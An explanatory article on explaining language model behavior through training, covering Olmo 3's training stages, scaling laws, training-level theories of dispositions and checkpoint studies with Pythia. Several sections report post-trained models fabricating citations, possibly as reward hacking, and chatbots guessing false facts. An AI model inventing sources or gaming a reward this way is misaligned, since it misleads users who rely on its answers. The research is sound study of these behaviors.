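# Explaining language model behavior by training processes rather than by particular models

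## How a language model is trained and what a disposition is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment (a token) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. What a model writes depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. Researchers therefore study a model's behavior by experiment, measuring, for example, how often it invents a source or drops a correct answer when a user objects. Most of this work examines finished models, but another approach tries to explain a behavior by the training that produced it.

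The case for a second approach starts from the difficulty that a finding about one model may not apply to its successor. Suppose a team finds in March that a chatbot invents a source in a third of its answers to legal questions, and by autumn the company has replaced the model. The team's figure was right for the old model. Whether it holds for the new one depends on whether the behavior was an accident of one training run or came from data and methods that both models share, and the figure alone cannot settle which. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe models as snapshots of a process that unfolds over time, and argue that an account of the process could apply to any model it produces.

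### From random weights to an assistant

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to follow a model's training from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage. The largest model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, has 32 billion weights (also called parameters) and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The weights begin as random numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a passage of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average loss, then repeats this with new text. Olmo 3 32B trained this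 way on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The model learns grammar, facts and how to continue a text in almost any voice just by lowering this loss. The loss depends on truth or courtesy only where they make the next token easier to predict.

Two shorter stages keep the same objective but change the text. Midtraining uses 100 billion tokens per run, with much more mathematics, code and question answering. The next stage uses another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, to extend how much text the model can handle at once. The result is a base model, which has so far been trained only to predict text. The choice of data can change behavior abruptly even in these stages. When Ettinger and colleagues left the special markers that separate turns of a chat in the midtraining data, the model produced those markers in its answers. Its score on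 a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.4 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When they replaced the markers with ordinary text, the score was 46.0.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, defines this as continued training on example conversations, with the loss computed only on the assistant's replies. The model is still learning to predict text, so it comes to imitate the format, tone and reasoning of whoever wrote the replies, and to refuse the requests they refuse. Olmo 3 Think 32B was fine-tuned on about 2.25 million such examples, many with reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

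Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, instead of single examples. For each prompt, training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Olmo 3's developers used 200,000 prompts, with better answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and worse ones from a model about a fiftieth of that size. They had found that training Olmo 3 further to imitate the larger model's answers made it perform worse. Pairing such answers with bad ones made them useful again, so the effect of training data depends partly on the training objective.

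In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a scoring system grades them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the general form of the update:

change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

Here π(answer | prompt) is the probability the model gives to its answer, ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely, and Ψ is a score for the answer. The update makes the answer more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to human preferences, and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of itself. Olmo 3's developers dropped the penalty. They graded mathematics against known answers, ran code against tests, used small programs to check whether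 responses followed instructions, and had another language model grade ordinary chat.

They set Ψ by comparing answers to the same prompt. If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 each, the average reward is 0.25. Ψ is each answer's reward minus this average, so it is 0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, Ψ is zero for every answer and the model doesn't change. This kind of reinforcement learning works on variation already present in the model's answers, making some more common than others.

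Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32B model after each stage of post-training. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 both come from the reinforcement learning stage.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
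| General chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Preference optimization added more than nine points on general chat. Reinforcement learning then erased that gain, while the score for following precise instructions nearly doubled. The model was rewarded for following precise instructions on about 30,000 of the roughly 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts, which plausibly explains at least that improvement.

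### Checkpoints, seeds, lineages and versions

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save at one point in training. Each column of scores in the table belongs to one checkpoint. A model version is a released model, or a dated snapshot of one, as users see it. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Olmo 3 Think 32B are checkpoints from the same reinforcement learning run, saved after 750 and 2,300 steps respectively, though they look like two products.

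Chance also affects training through the starting weights and the order of the data. A random seed is a number that fixes both, so running the same program with the same seed should repeat the same run. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining for the 32B model twice with different seeds. The resulting models scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of mathematics tests, and 38.4 and 39.3 on code. The developers then averaged the two sets of weights, and the merged model scored higher than both, with 69.7 on mathematics and 39.7 on code. Two runs are too few to show how much scores vary between seeds, but they do show that two models can differ by a point or so without any difference in data or method.

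A lineage is a base model together with the models that developers make from it by post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, includes the Olmo 3 7B lineage. Its developers post-trained a single base model in three separate ways: for explicit reasoning, for conversation, and with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Differences among the three resulting models come from post-training, while a trait they all share may come from the base model.

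The training regime, or recipe, is the combination of architecture, data, objectives, order of stages and scale. Outsiders seldom know all of it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits what developers disclose about pretraining. Developers documented the model's stages for all 41 entries and gave the size of the data for 37, but only three entries met the standard for describing which subject areas the data covered. None of those three was among the 27 entries for models with public weights but without a fully open recipe. Research on training therefore relies heavily on open model suites, which are families of models released with their checkpoints and training data.

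### A disposition is a rate

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions. Language models normally pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce an invented source one time and an honest "I don't know" the next. Researchers therefore use many trials to estimate the probability that a given model shows the behavior under those conditions. If *k* of *n* answers show it, the estimate is *k*/*n*.

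Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked a set of models with public weights 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Base models fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, and post-trained models at 56.7%. A single transcript with a fabricated citation could have come from either group. Anyone who collects 20 independent answers from a model with the 4.8% rate has a 63% chance (1 − 0.952²⁰) of finding at least one fabrication, and a model with the 56.7% rate still gives a clean answer 43% of the time. One transcript therefore proves that a behavior is possible but gives very little information about how often it occurs. A hundred answers give a better estimate, but it is still imprecise. If five of them contain fabrications, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%.

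A disposition is defined by the conditions as well as the model. Naboulsi also kept the weights fixed and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. The claim "this model fabricates citations" is therefore incomplete without the questions, wording and settings. Naboulsi considers it possible that training rewarded answers that merely look well sourced, but simply following the request would produce the same rates, so the rates do not establish the cause.

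Scores also vary when the same model is tested repeatedly. Ettinger and colleagues ran each test three times on 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.9 on IFEval, another test of following instructions. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, the GPQA score fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be noise. The IFEval score rose by 4.8, which is hard to attribute to random sampling.

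### The scaling law for loss

One property of a model does follow from its training regime by a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to their final losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss per token at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human text is not fully predictable. The term A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A and B scale these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

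Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is therefore 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.08, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.16. Adding these to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 14% for the correct next token.

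Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, revised these constants by refitting the equation to 240 data points recovered from a graph. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published exponents. Their constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658) give a loss of about 1.97 for the same model. This is close to the earlier total, but the data term drops from 0.16 to 0.08 and a higher floor offsets this. Doubling the training text would lower the loss by about 0.029 under the old constants and 0.017 under the new ones.

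Such differences matter when the law is used to extrapolate. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve from the standard method did. Far beyond the data, the curves for each set gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the errors of the 2022 formula grew as the gap between the small runs and the large run widened. The law describes a real regularity, but its constants are still unsettled.

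Even a perfect version of the equation would predict only average prediction error. It has no term for sycophancy, refusal or fabrication, and whether dispositions follow curves of their own is a separate empirical question. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Olmo 3 Think 32B share one base model, so N and D are identical and the equation predicts the same loss for both, but their safety scores are 68.8 and 83.6, respectively.

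Loss can also fall during pretraining while a model temporarily gets worse at a particular task, so tracking loss alone can miss the change. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a small model from Pythia, an open model suite, on a task that requires picking the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the average loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80, while accuracy on the names dropped below chance and then recovered.

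A lower pretraining loss does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero during training. For one model with a billion parameters, a weight decay of 0.1 gave a pretraining loss of 2.609, and 1.0 gave a higher loss of 2.706. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the model with the higher loss did noticeably better.

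## The case for theories about training

Biderman and colleagues want theories that predict capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behavior the way the scaling law predicts loss, and they argue that researchers will only find them by studying training. Most researchers who study model behavior ask why a finished model gave a certain output for a certain input. Biderman and colleagues grant that this helps a company that is accountable for its product, but they think scientists should ask why the model developed the behavior at all. The answer would apply to any model the training process produces.

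Developers usually train a model on lightly curated data and then correct whatever goes wrong, a practice that has been called "fix it in post", after the film-making phrase. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when users asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied, but the model itself was still biased. Anyone who studied only the patched product would have learned little about what the next image model would draw.

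Biderman and colleagues take their standard for theories from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who listed the characteristics of a good theory in 1977. They split his consistency criterion in two, which makes six criteria. A theory should predict correctly, avoid contradicting itself, agree with other accepted theories, reach beyond the observations that prompted it, rest on few independent assumptions, and lead to new discoveries. They do not apply these criteria to AI research, most of which they think produces no theories to evaluate. A table of refusal rates for one chatbot, for example, may be accurate, but it has no scope because it implies nothing about any other model.

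Darwin's moth is an example of a successful prediction. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar in a spur nearly 30 centimeters long. Only an insect with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar could pollinate it, so he predicted that such a moth existed. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. The equivalent in AI would be to predict a model's dispositions before its training run begins, but researchers rarely predict anything except loss that early.

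Memorization, where a model reproduces passages of its training text word for word, is one of the exceptions. The team behind Pythia, the open model suite, predicted that a model would be more likely to memorize text it met late in training. Their first experiments showed no effect of order, but later studies with better methods did. The prediction rested on a causal explanation and could have turned out wrong, which is what Biderman and colleagues are asking for.

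Biderman and colleagues name three abilities that would show progress. Researchers could predict a model's properties from its training setup, ideally before the run starts. They could intervene when a run is heading toward a bad result, while there is still time to redirect it. And they could choose the properties they want, then design a training procedure that reliably produces them. This kind of design is still a long way off, even for modest goals. For example, a developer might want an image model to draw women in each profession as often as women hold that job in US labor statistics. Setting the share of women in the training pictures to the target rate does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

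The ability to predict a model's properties or find a good training recipe is a sign of understanding, but it should not be treated as the goal. A researcher could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying enough of them, and still have no idea why the curve fits or the recipe works.

### Where the idea comes from

Naomi Saphra, one of that paper's six authors, made a version of the argument in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 article in The Gradient. The title refers to methods that look inside a finished network and ignore how it developed. Europeans once believed that a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable to a guest. Once biologists considered how the behavior evolved, the bird seemed instead to have been tricked. Both explanations fit what happens at the nest, so watching it can't show which is right. Saphra argues that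 a structure inside a trained network can mislead in the same way, because it may have had a function early in training and have none now, like the human tailbone. She proposes running the same analysis on several earlier checkpoints as well as the last one, which takes little extra work.

She also concedes that watching a model train is only observation, and that causal claims require interventions. She grants that some claims can be established without studying a model's training, such as the claim that a particular neuron responds to a particular property of the text.

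Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's tutorial *Physics of Language Models*, given at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, presents experiments that pretrain models on synthetic data and vary the data's amount, type, difficulty and format. The stated aim is to find laws that hold for all language models, whereas a benchmark would describe one version of GPT or Llama.

An earlier paper, *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), distinguished between an artifact and a procedure. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT, a language model from Google, and most relied on the same released weights. Their conclusions held for that artifact, but it was unclear whether they also held for the procedure, meaning the architecture, training data, loss function and method of setting the starting weights. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained 25 new copies of BERT with different random seeds.

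Taken literally, "any model the process produces" covers only reruns of the same training recipe. A successor comes from a changed recipe, such as one with more text or a new reward. A theory of the old process applies to the successor only if it also describes how changing the recipe changes the outcome. The argument for lasting theories therefore needs further premises to cover successors.

### The argument in steps

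Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Developers replace model versions quickly.
2. A new version shares many features of its training with the version it replaces.
3. Dispositions depend on those features in a stable way.
4. Researchers who want generalizations that last should therefore state them over features of training.

Models are replaced quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked whether the fifteen models it names could still be queried, and by 17 August 2026 ten could not. Losing access to a model does not make earlier findings about it false. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist that separates reports of how one system behaved at one time from generalizations. A report of past behavior stays true, but a paper that suggests the behavior will recur, or credits the model with a trait, has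 generalized and needs more support.

Successors also probably share much of their training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a parallel case for a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They observe that developers have converged on similar practices as models have grown, and that the same phenomena increasingly appear across different systems and tasks. They also point out that training is in principle fully observable, since the architecture, data, task and learning rule are explicit and researchers can record every weight. This holds for whoever runs the training, but outsiders see much less. The audit *What Carries Forward?* found that developers do not consistently repeat or extend earlier disclosures when they release a new model, so outsiders often cannot tell what a successor has inherited.

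The case for theories about training relies mostly on the claim that dispositions depend on training in a stable way. Reasoning alone can't establish this claim, so it has to be tested for each disposition. It could fail for a given disposition because the outcome depends on chance, or because the elements of training interact so strongly that each new training recipe follows its own rule.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) provide some of the better evidence in *Embers of Autoregression*. They derived predictions from the task, data and architecture of a language model before testing anything. One prediction was that a model trained to predict Internet text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because every letter has exactly one correct replacement. GPT-4 decoded the cipher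 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse the order of words in a list, the figures were 97% and 53%.

A year later McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the work on OpenAI's o1, which had extra training for reasoning. It did much better on many of the tasks but was still more accurate when the text was probable. The effect therefore had the same direction in the new model, though not the same size. However, McCoy and colleagues varied only the questions they gave to finished models, so they did not test whether changing the training would change the disposition.

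Even if dispositions depend on training in a stable way, the argument shows only that researchers *should* state lasting laws in terms of features of training. Showing that they *must* would require ruling out every alternative. Successive models may share other things, such as an internal mechanism that many different training recipes produce, and a law about that mechanism could last just as long. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott independently reached much the same position as Biderman and colleagues, and defends the weaker claim. Trott argues that a model's causal history should inform any scientific understanding of it, but that the field is too young to be confident about the right level of explanation.

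### What a training-level law would look like

The law would give a disposition as a function of the training regime:

rate(*s*) = *f*(architecture, data, objective, scale, stage; test conditions) + *u*(*s*)

Here rate(*s*) is how often a model from the run with random seed *s* shows the behavior under the stated test conditions. The function *f* is the average rate over all seeds, and *u*(*s*) is how much one run differs from that average. Sellam and colleagues also define a procedure's performance as an average over seeds, and estimate it by averaging over the runs they have.

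Suppose five runs of one recipe produce models that invent sources in 20%, 24%, 25%, 27% and 34% of answers. Averaging them gives an estimate of 26% for *f*. A sixth run at 31% would be unremarkable, but a user who saw only the first and sixth models might conclude that the developer had made things worse. A researcher who averages over seeds is also choosing what to explain. As Biderman and colleagues note, averaging treats the details of each run as noise.

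The function need not be an exact formula. A law may give only a direction (more of this data, less of that behavior) or a floor below which the rate cannot fall, but it must state its limits. Simon and colleagues want their theory to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops working, as physicists are when they teach a law together with its range. They expect learning mechanics to break down for many small or hand-built networks. A law about a disposition might be limited to models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, pretrained mostly on English web text, before any post-training. Specifying English matters because, as Biderman and colleagues complain, researchers make claims about language models in general when they have studied models trained on data that is often at least 90% English.

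### How a law differs from a fitted curve

A formula with the right variables could still merely summarize past training runs. To distinguish explanations from summaries, Woodward (2000) proposed in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that a generalization explains something if it is *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the variables in it. Woodward was writing about fields such as biology and economics, where few generalizations hold everywhere.

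A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm because low air pressure causes both. This correlation is useful for forecasting, but it breaks if someone fixes the needle at "low", since that doesn't cause a storm. The barometer reading therefore doesn't explain the storm. The ideal gas law still holds when someone intervenes. For example, heating a gas in a rigid container raises its pressure by the amount the law gives.

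It is easy to find patterns that predict language models' behavior without explaining it. If a company's models invent fewer sources with each release, a chart of that trend by release date may predict the next model's behavior quite well. But if the company finished a model and waited six months to release it, the delay would not change the model's answers. The release date is only correlated with whatever the company changed in training.

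For Woodward, an intervention must change the chosen variable, affect the outcome only through that variable, and be uncorrelated with other causes of the outcome. A researcher who wants to know how legal documents affect a model therefore has to replace them with neutral text, because deleting them would also reduce the amount of text the model trains on. Ordinary product releases fall far short of this standard. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models with public weights, found that many releases changed the architecture, data, amount of training and procedure all at once. Language models coded the reports for that review, and no human has checked the coding yet. If the review is right, comparing such a release with its predecessor shows which model scored higher but not which change caused the difference.

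It therefore doesn't matter whether someone found the relation by fitting a curve. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to runs in which they had set the model size and the amount of text themselves, so within the range they tested, it describes what happens when a developer changes either one.

Invariance also comes in degrees, which Woodward illustrates with an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a driver can work out exactly how the position of the gas pedal determines a car's speed. The relation holds under many interventions on the pedal. It fails on a hill, in a headwind or after a change of spark plugs, while the laws of thermodynamics hold in all of these cases. Woodward concludes that the pedal explains the speed within these limits, but that the explanation is shallow. The Chinchilla constants may also provide only a shallow explanation, since they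 might not hold for a different architecture or mix of text.

This view is more generous than that of Biderman and colleagues, who regard a predictor without a reason behind it as another unexplained success. It also gives another reason to prefer "should" to "must". Naboulsi found that asking post-trained models for citations sharply increases fabrication. Anyone can use this relation by changing the prompt, so it explains something about those models even though it contains no variable for training. A law about training would be a deeper explanation only if it held across a wider range of changes, including changes of model.

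### Rewriting one observation

On 11 May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A claim about how this version tends to behave, such as "DeepSeek-V3 gives false birthdays for little-known people in most of its answers", would need tests with many more people and trials.

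Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument relies on the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical result that the share of facts seen only once so far is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. So about a fifth of the birthdays in fresh text of the same kind will be absent from the training data. A model that matches the distribution of its training text has to give roughly that much probability to these unseen birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

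The condition that the model matches its training text is essential. An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala includes it as a separate term:

false statements ≥ one-time facts − miscalibration − small sampling terms

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by changing the training data. They started with very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 statements about films while varying how often facts repeated. As the share of one-time facts went from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a law without the miscalibration term would have failed, because it would have required 100% of statements to be false when every fact appeared only once.

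Miao and Kearns then held the share of one-time facts fixed and made the models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training examples, as little as 5%. This cut false statements by up to 40%. The relation between one-time facts and false statements also held in larger language models that they fine-tuned on short biographies. When they tried to treat the bound as an equation, the coefficients varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data. A curve fitted to one setup would therefore not carry over to the others, although the direction of the relation stayed the same across the changes they made.

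The step from one-time facts alone to one-time facts minus miscalibration resembles Woodward's example of the step from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation. The van der Waals equation adds terms for the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them, so it still works in conditions where the ideal gas law fails.

The chatbot that Kalai and colleagues questioned, DeepSeek-V3, had been through post-training, which the argument so far doesn't cover. A post-trained model could avoid every false birthday by always replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this by optimizing for tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. This suggests another training-level claim,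 about the objective: a model should give fewer false birthdays if post-training penalizes wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, as its app served it in May 2025, gives false birthdays for little-known people in most answers | Many trials with that version, on many people, in which most answers are correct or admit ignorance | A successor that answers correctly |
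| A base model's rate of false birthdays is at least the share of one-time birthdays minus miscalibration | A base model whose rate is clearly below that floor | A chatbot that declines to answer, or a base model far above the floor |
| Penalizing wrong answers in post-training lowers the rate of false birthdays | Copies of one base model, post-trained with and without the penalty over several seeds, that show the same rate | A single false birthday from a model trained with the penalty |

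The floor for base models is a theorem, so an experiment that found a model below this floor would show that real training does not meet the theorem's assumptions, not that the mathematics is wrong. One such assumption is that the training text is a random sample of independent facts. To run that experiment on a commercial model, a researcher would have to count how often each birthday appears in its training data, which few developers release.

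## Explaining behavior by how it develops during training

A developmental explanation of a trait establishes when the trait appears during training, what appears before it, and what happens to it if someone delays or blocks the precursor. Comparing finished models can show that a change in training changed a disposition, but not what happened during the run. Suppose a component that tracks open brackets appears at step 4,000, and the model begins to close its brackets correctly at step 5,000. The component may cause the new skill, or both may result from something the model learned earlier. If researchers delay the component by 3,000 steps and the skill also arrives 3,000 steps late, it becomes much more credible that the component causes the skill.

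### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists have long separated this kind of explanation from others. Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behavior, asked four questions about any behavior, and *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) adapted them to machines. The table applies the questions to birdsong and to the fabricated chatbot citations that Naboulsi measured. The chatbot entries are hypotheses.

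| Question | A bird's song | A chatbot's fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what produces the behavior now? | The nerves and muscles that control the voice | Computations that turn a request for sources into an invented one |
| Development: how did this individual acquire it? | Learning from adult birds | A rise in the rate at some point in training, after the model had learned what citations look like |
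| Function: which effects help the behavior persist? | Attracting mates | Answers that look well sourced please users, so developers keep models that give them |
| Evolution: what did earlier generations pass on? | The songs of ancestral species | Data and methods that developers reuse from earlier models |

Different kinds of explanation for the same behavior can both be correct. Rahwan and colleagues point out that learning and evolution each explain a bird's song, but a complete account needs both. Similarly, one researcher might explain a fabricated citation by the computation that produced it, and another by the training data behind it. Both can be right and still disagree about which finding will hold for the next model.

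Rahwan and colleagues use "development" broadly to cover the engineer's design choices, the training data, the machine's own experience and updates after release. Most developmental research on language models is narrower and follows one set of weights through one training run.

They also list ways in which machines evolve differently from animals. People design each machine for a purpose. A software update can copy one car's new behavior to millions of others at once, while patents and privacy laws can stop a trait from spreading. What a new model version inherits from earlier ones therefore depends on what companies decide to reuse.

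### Running one test on every checkpoint

To follow how a model's behavior develops, researchers need checkpoints from throughout its training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models for this purpose in *Pythia*. They trained one set of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and a second set of the same sizes on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model received the same text in the same order. The release includes the data, the code and a tool that reconstructs the exact text a model received at each step.

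A full Pythia run has 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model, starting with one before training, then one at each of steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The doubling intervals capture the start of training, when a model can change greatly within a few dozen steps. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, wanted smoother spacing for their own models, so they steadily increased the gap between checkpoints from 100 steps at the start of a million-step run to 25,000 at the end, which gave 222 checkpoints. The Allen Institute's Olmo models also come with intermediate checkpoints, including some from post-training, whereas Pythia consists of base models only.

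A researcher chooses test items that do not appear in the training data, runs them on each checkpoint with the same settings, and plots the score against the training step. Chang and colleagues used a million tokens from text they had held out of training and recorded the surprisal of each, which is the loss on that token calculated with a base-2 logarithm. They repeated this for five training runs with different seeds, so each token has five learning curves.

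### What else changes as training proceeds

A curve of this kind shows that a trait appeared by a certain step, but other things change during training too. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it, so a trait may appear at step 10,000 because the rate changed there. Learning rates can also differ between model sizes. The smallest Pythia model had a rate more than eight times that of the largest, so at any given step the two differ in more than size.

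The text that a model receives around a given step could also cause a sudden change. Chang and colleagues could check this because they shuffled the data differently for each run. Predictions for individual tokens still improved and worsened abruptly at similar points in different runs. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves.

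They argue from this result that neither the kind of text nor the particular examples can explain why a change always comes at the same late point, because the text at every step was a random draw from the same collection and its order differed between runs. The model just before that point must therefore differ in some way from the model at the start. They conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others. The argument doesn't show which things must come first, and it doesn't rule out an effect of the learning-rate schedule, which was the same in all five runs.

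Tests that require written answers can mislead as well, because models early in training can't write coherent text. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens that these models wrote were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". If a researcher asks such a model whether a sentence is grammatical, the answer will be useless, whatever the model has learned about grammar. Researchers therefore often compare probabilities instead, which they can do at any checkpoint. BLiMP, for example, consists of pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, and a model scores a point when it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

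Comparing probabilities also keeps gradual improvement from looking sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with the same probability. As that probability rises steadily from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 3% to 11% to 35%. A researcher who records only whether the whole answer is correct will see a sharp rise.

This method works less well for an assistant's dispositions. A base model may give "you're right" a higher probability than "no" after a user's objection, but that doesn't measure how often the model backs down when it writes its own reply.

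### From word frequency to context

In the broadest checkpoint study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analyzed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested how well three simple quantities predict the probability that a model gives to a word.

Two of these quantities come from counting n-grams, which are sequences of *n* words. In the sentence "We fed the ducks at the pond", the unigram probability of "pond" is its frequency, perhaps one word in 100,000. The bigram probability is the share of occurrences of "the" that are followed by "pond". The 5-gram probability uses the previous four words. If "the ducks at the" occurs 100 times in a collection and "pond" comes next in 40 of them, the 5-gram probability is 0.4. When a sequence never occurs in the collection,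 the method uses a shorter one. The third quantity is semantic similarity, which measures how close a word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. "Pond" scores high because its meaning is close to that of "ducks".

Michaelov and colleagues used 18 small models that they trained themselves, along with the Pythia models and a set of GPT-2 reproductions. The 18 models had three architectures. In the transformer, the usual design, each token can draw directly on all earlier ones. Mamba and RWKV instead carry a running summary of the text forward. Six models of each architecture received the same sequences at the same steps. The test words came from more than 110,000 web sentences that were not in any model's training data.

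In every model, predictions came to correlate first with word frequencies, then with bigram probabilities, then with trigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer sequences grew, the correlation with shorter ones weakened. From step 80 on, the predictions of the 18 small models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures.

Frequent words also tend to appear in frequent sequences, so the researchers separated the three influences with a regression:

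log P(word) ≈ *b*₀ + *b*₁ log(unigram probability) + *b*₂ log(5-gram probability) + *b*₃(similarity)

The coefficients *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ measure how strongly each quantity predicts the model's output when the other two stay fixed. In the first phase of training, the coefficients for frequency and similarity rise from about zero, while the 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero. In the second phase, the frequency coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply. In the third, all of them level off.

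The 98% figure comes from the end of the first phase, when the regression explains between 86% and 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The models are still very poor at that point and predict little more than how common each word is. The fit then drops, most in the largest Pythia models, but never below 50%. By then the largest models have already begun to beat the smaller ones on standard tests, so much of what makes a model useful probably lies in the variance that the three quantities do not explain.

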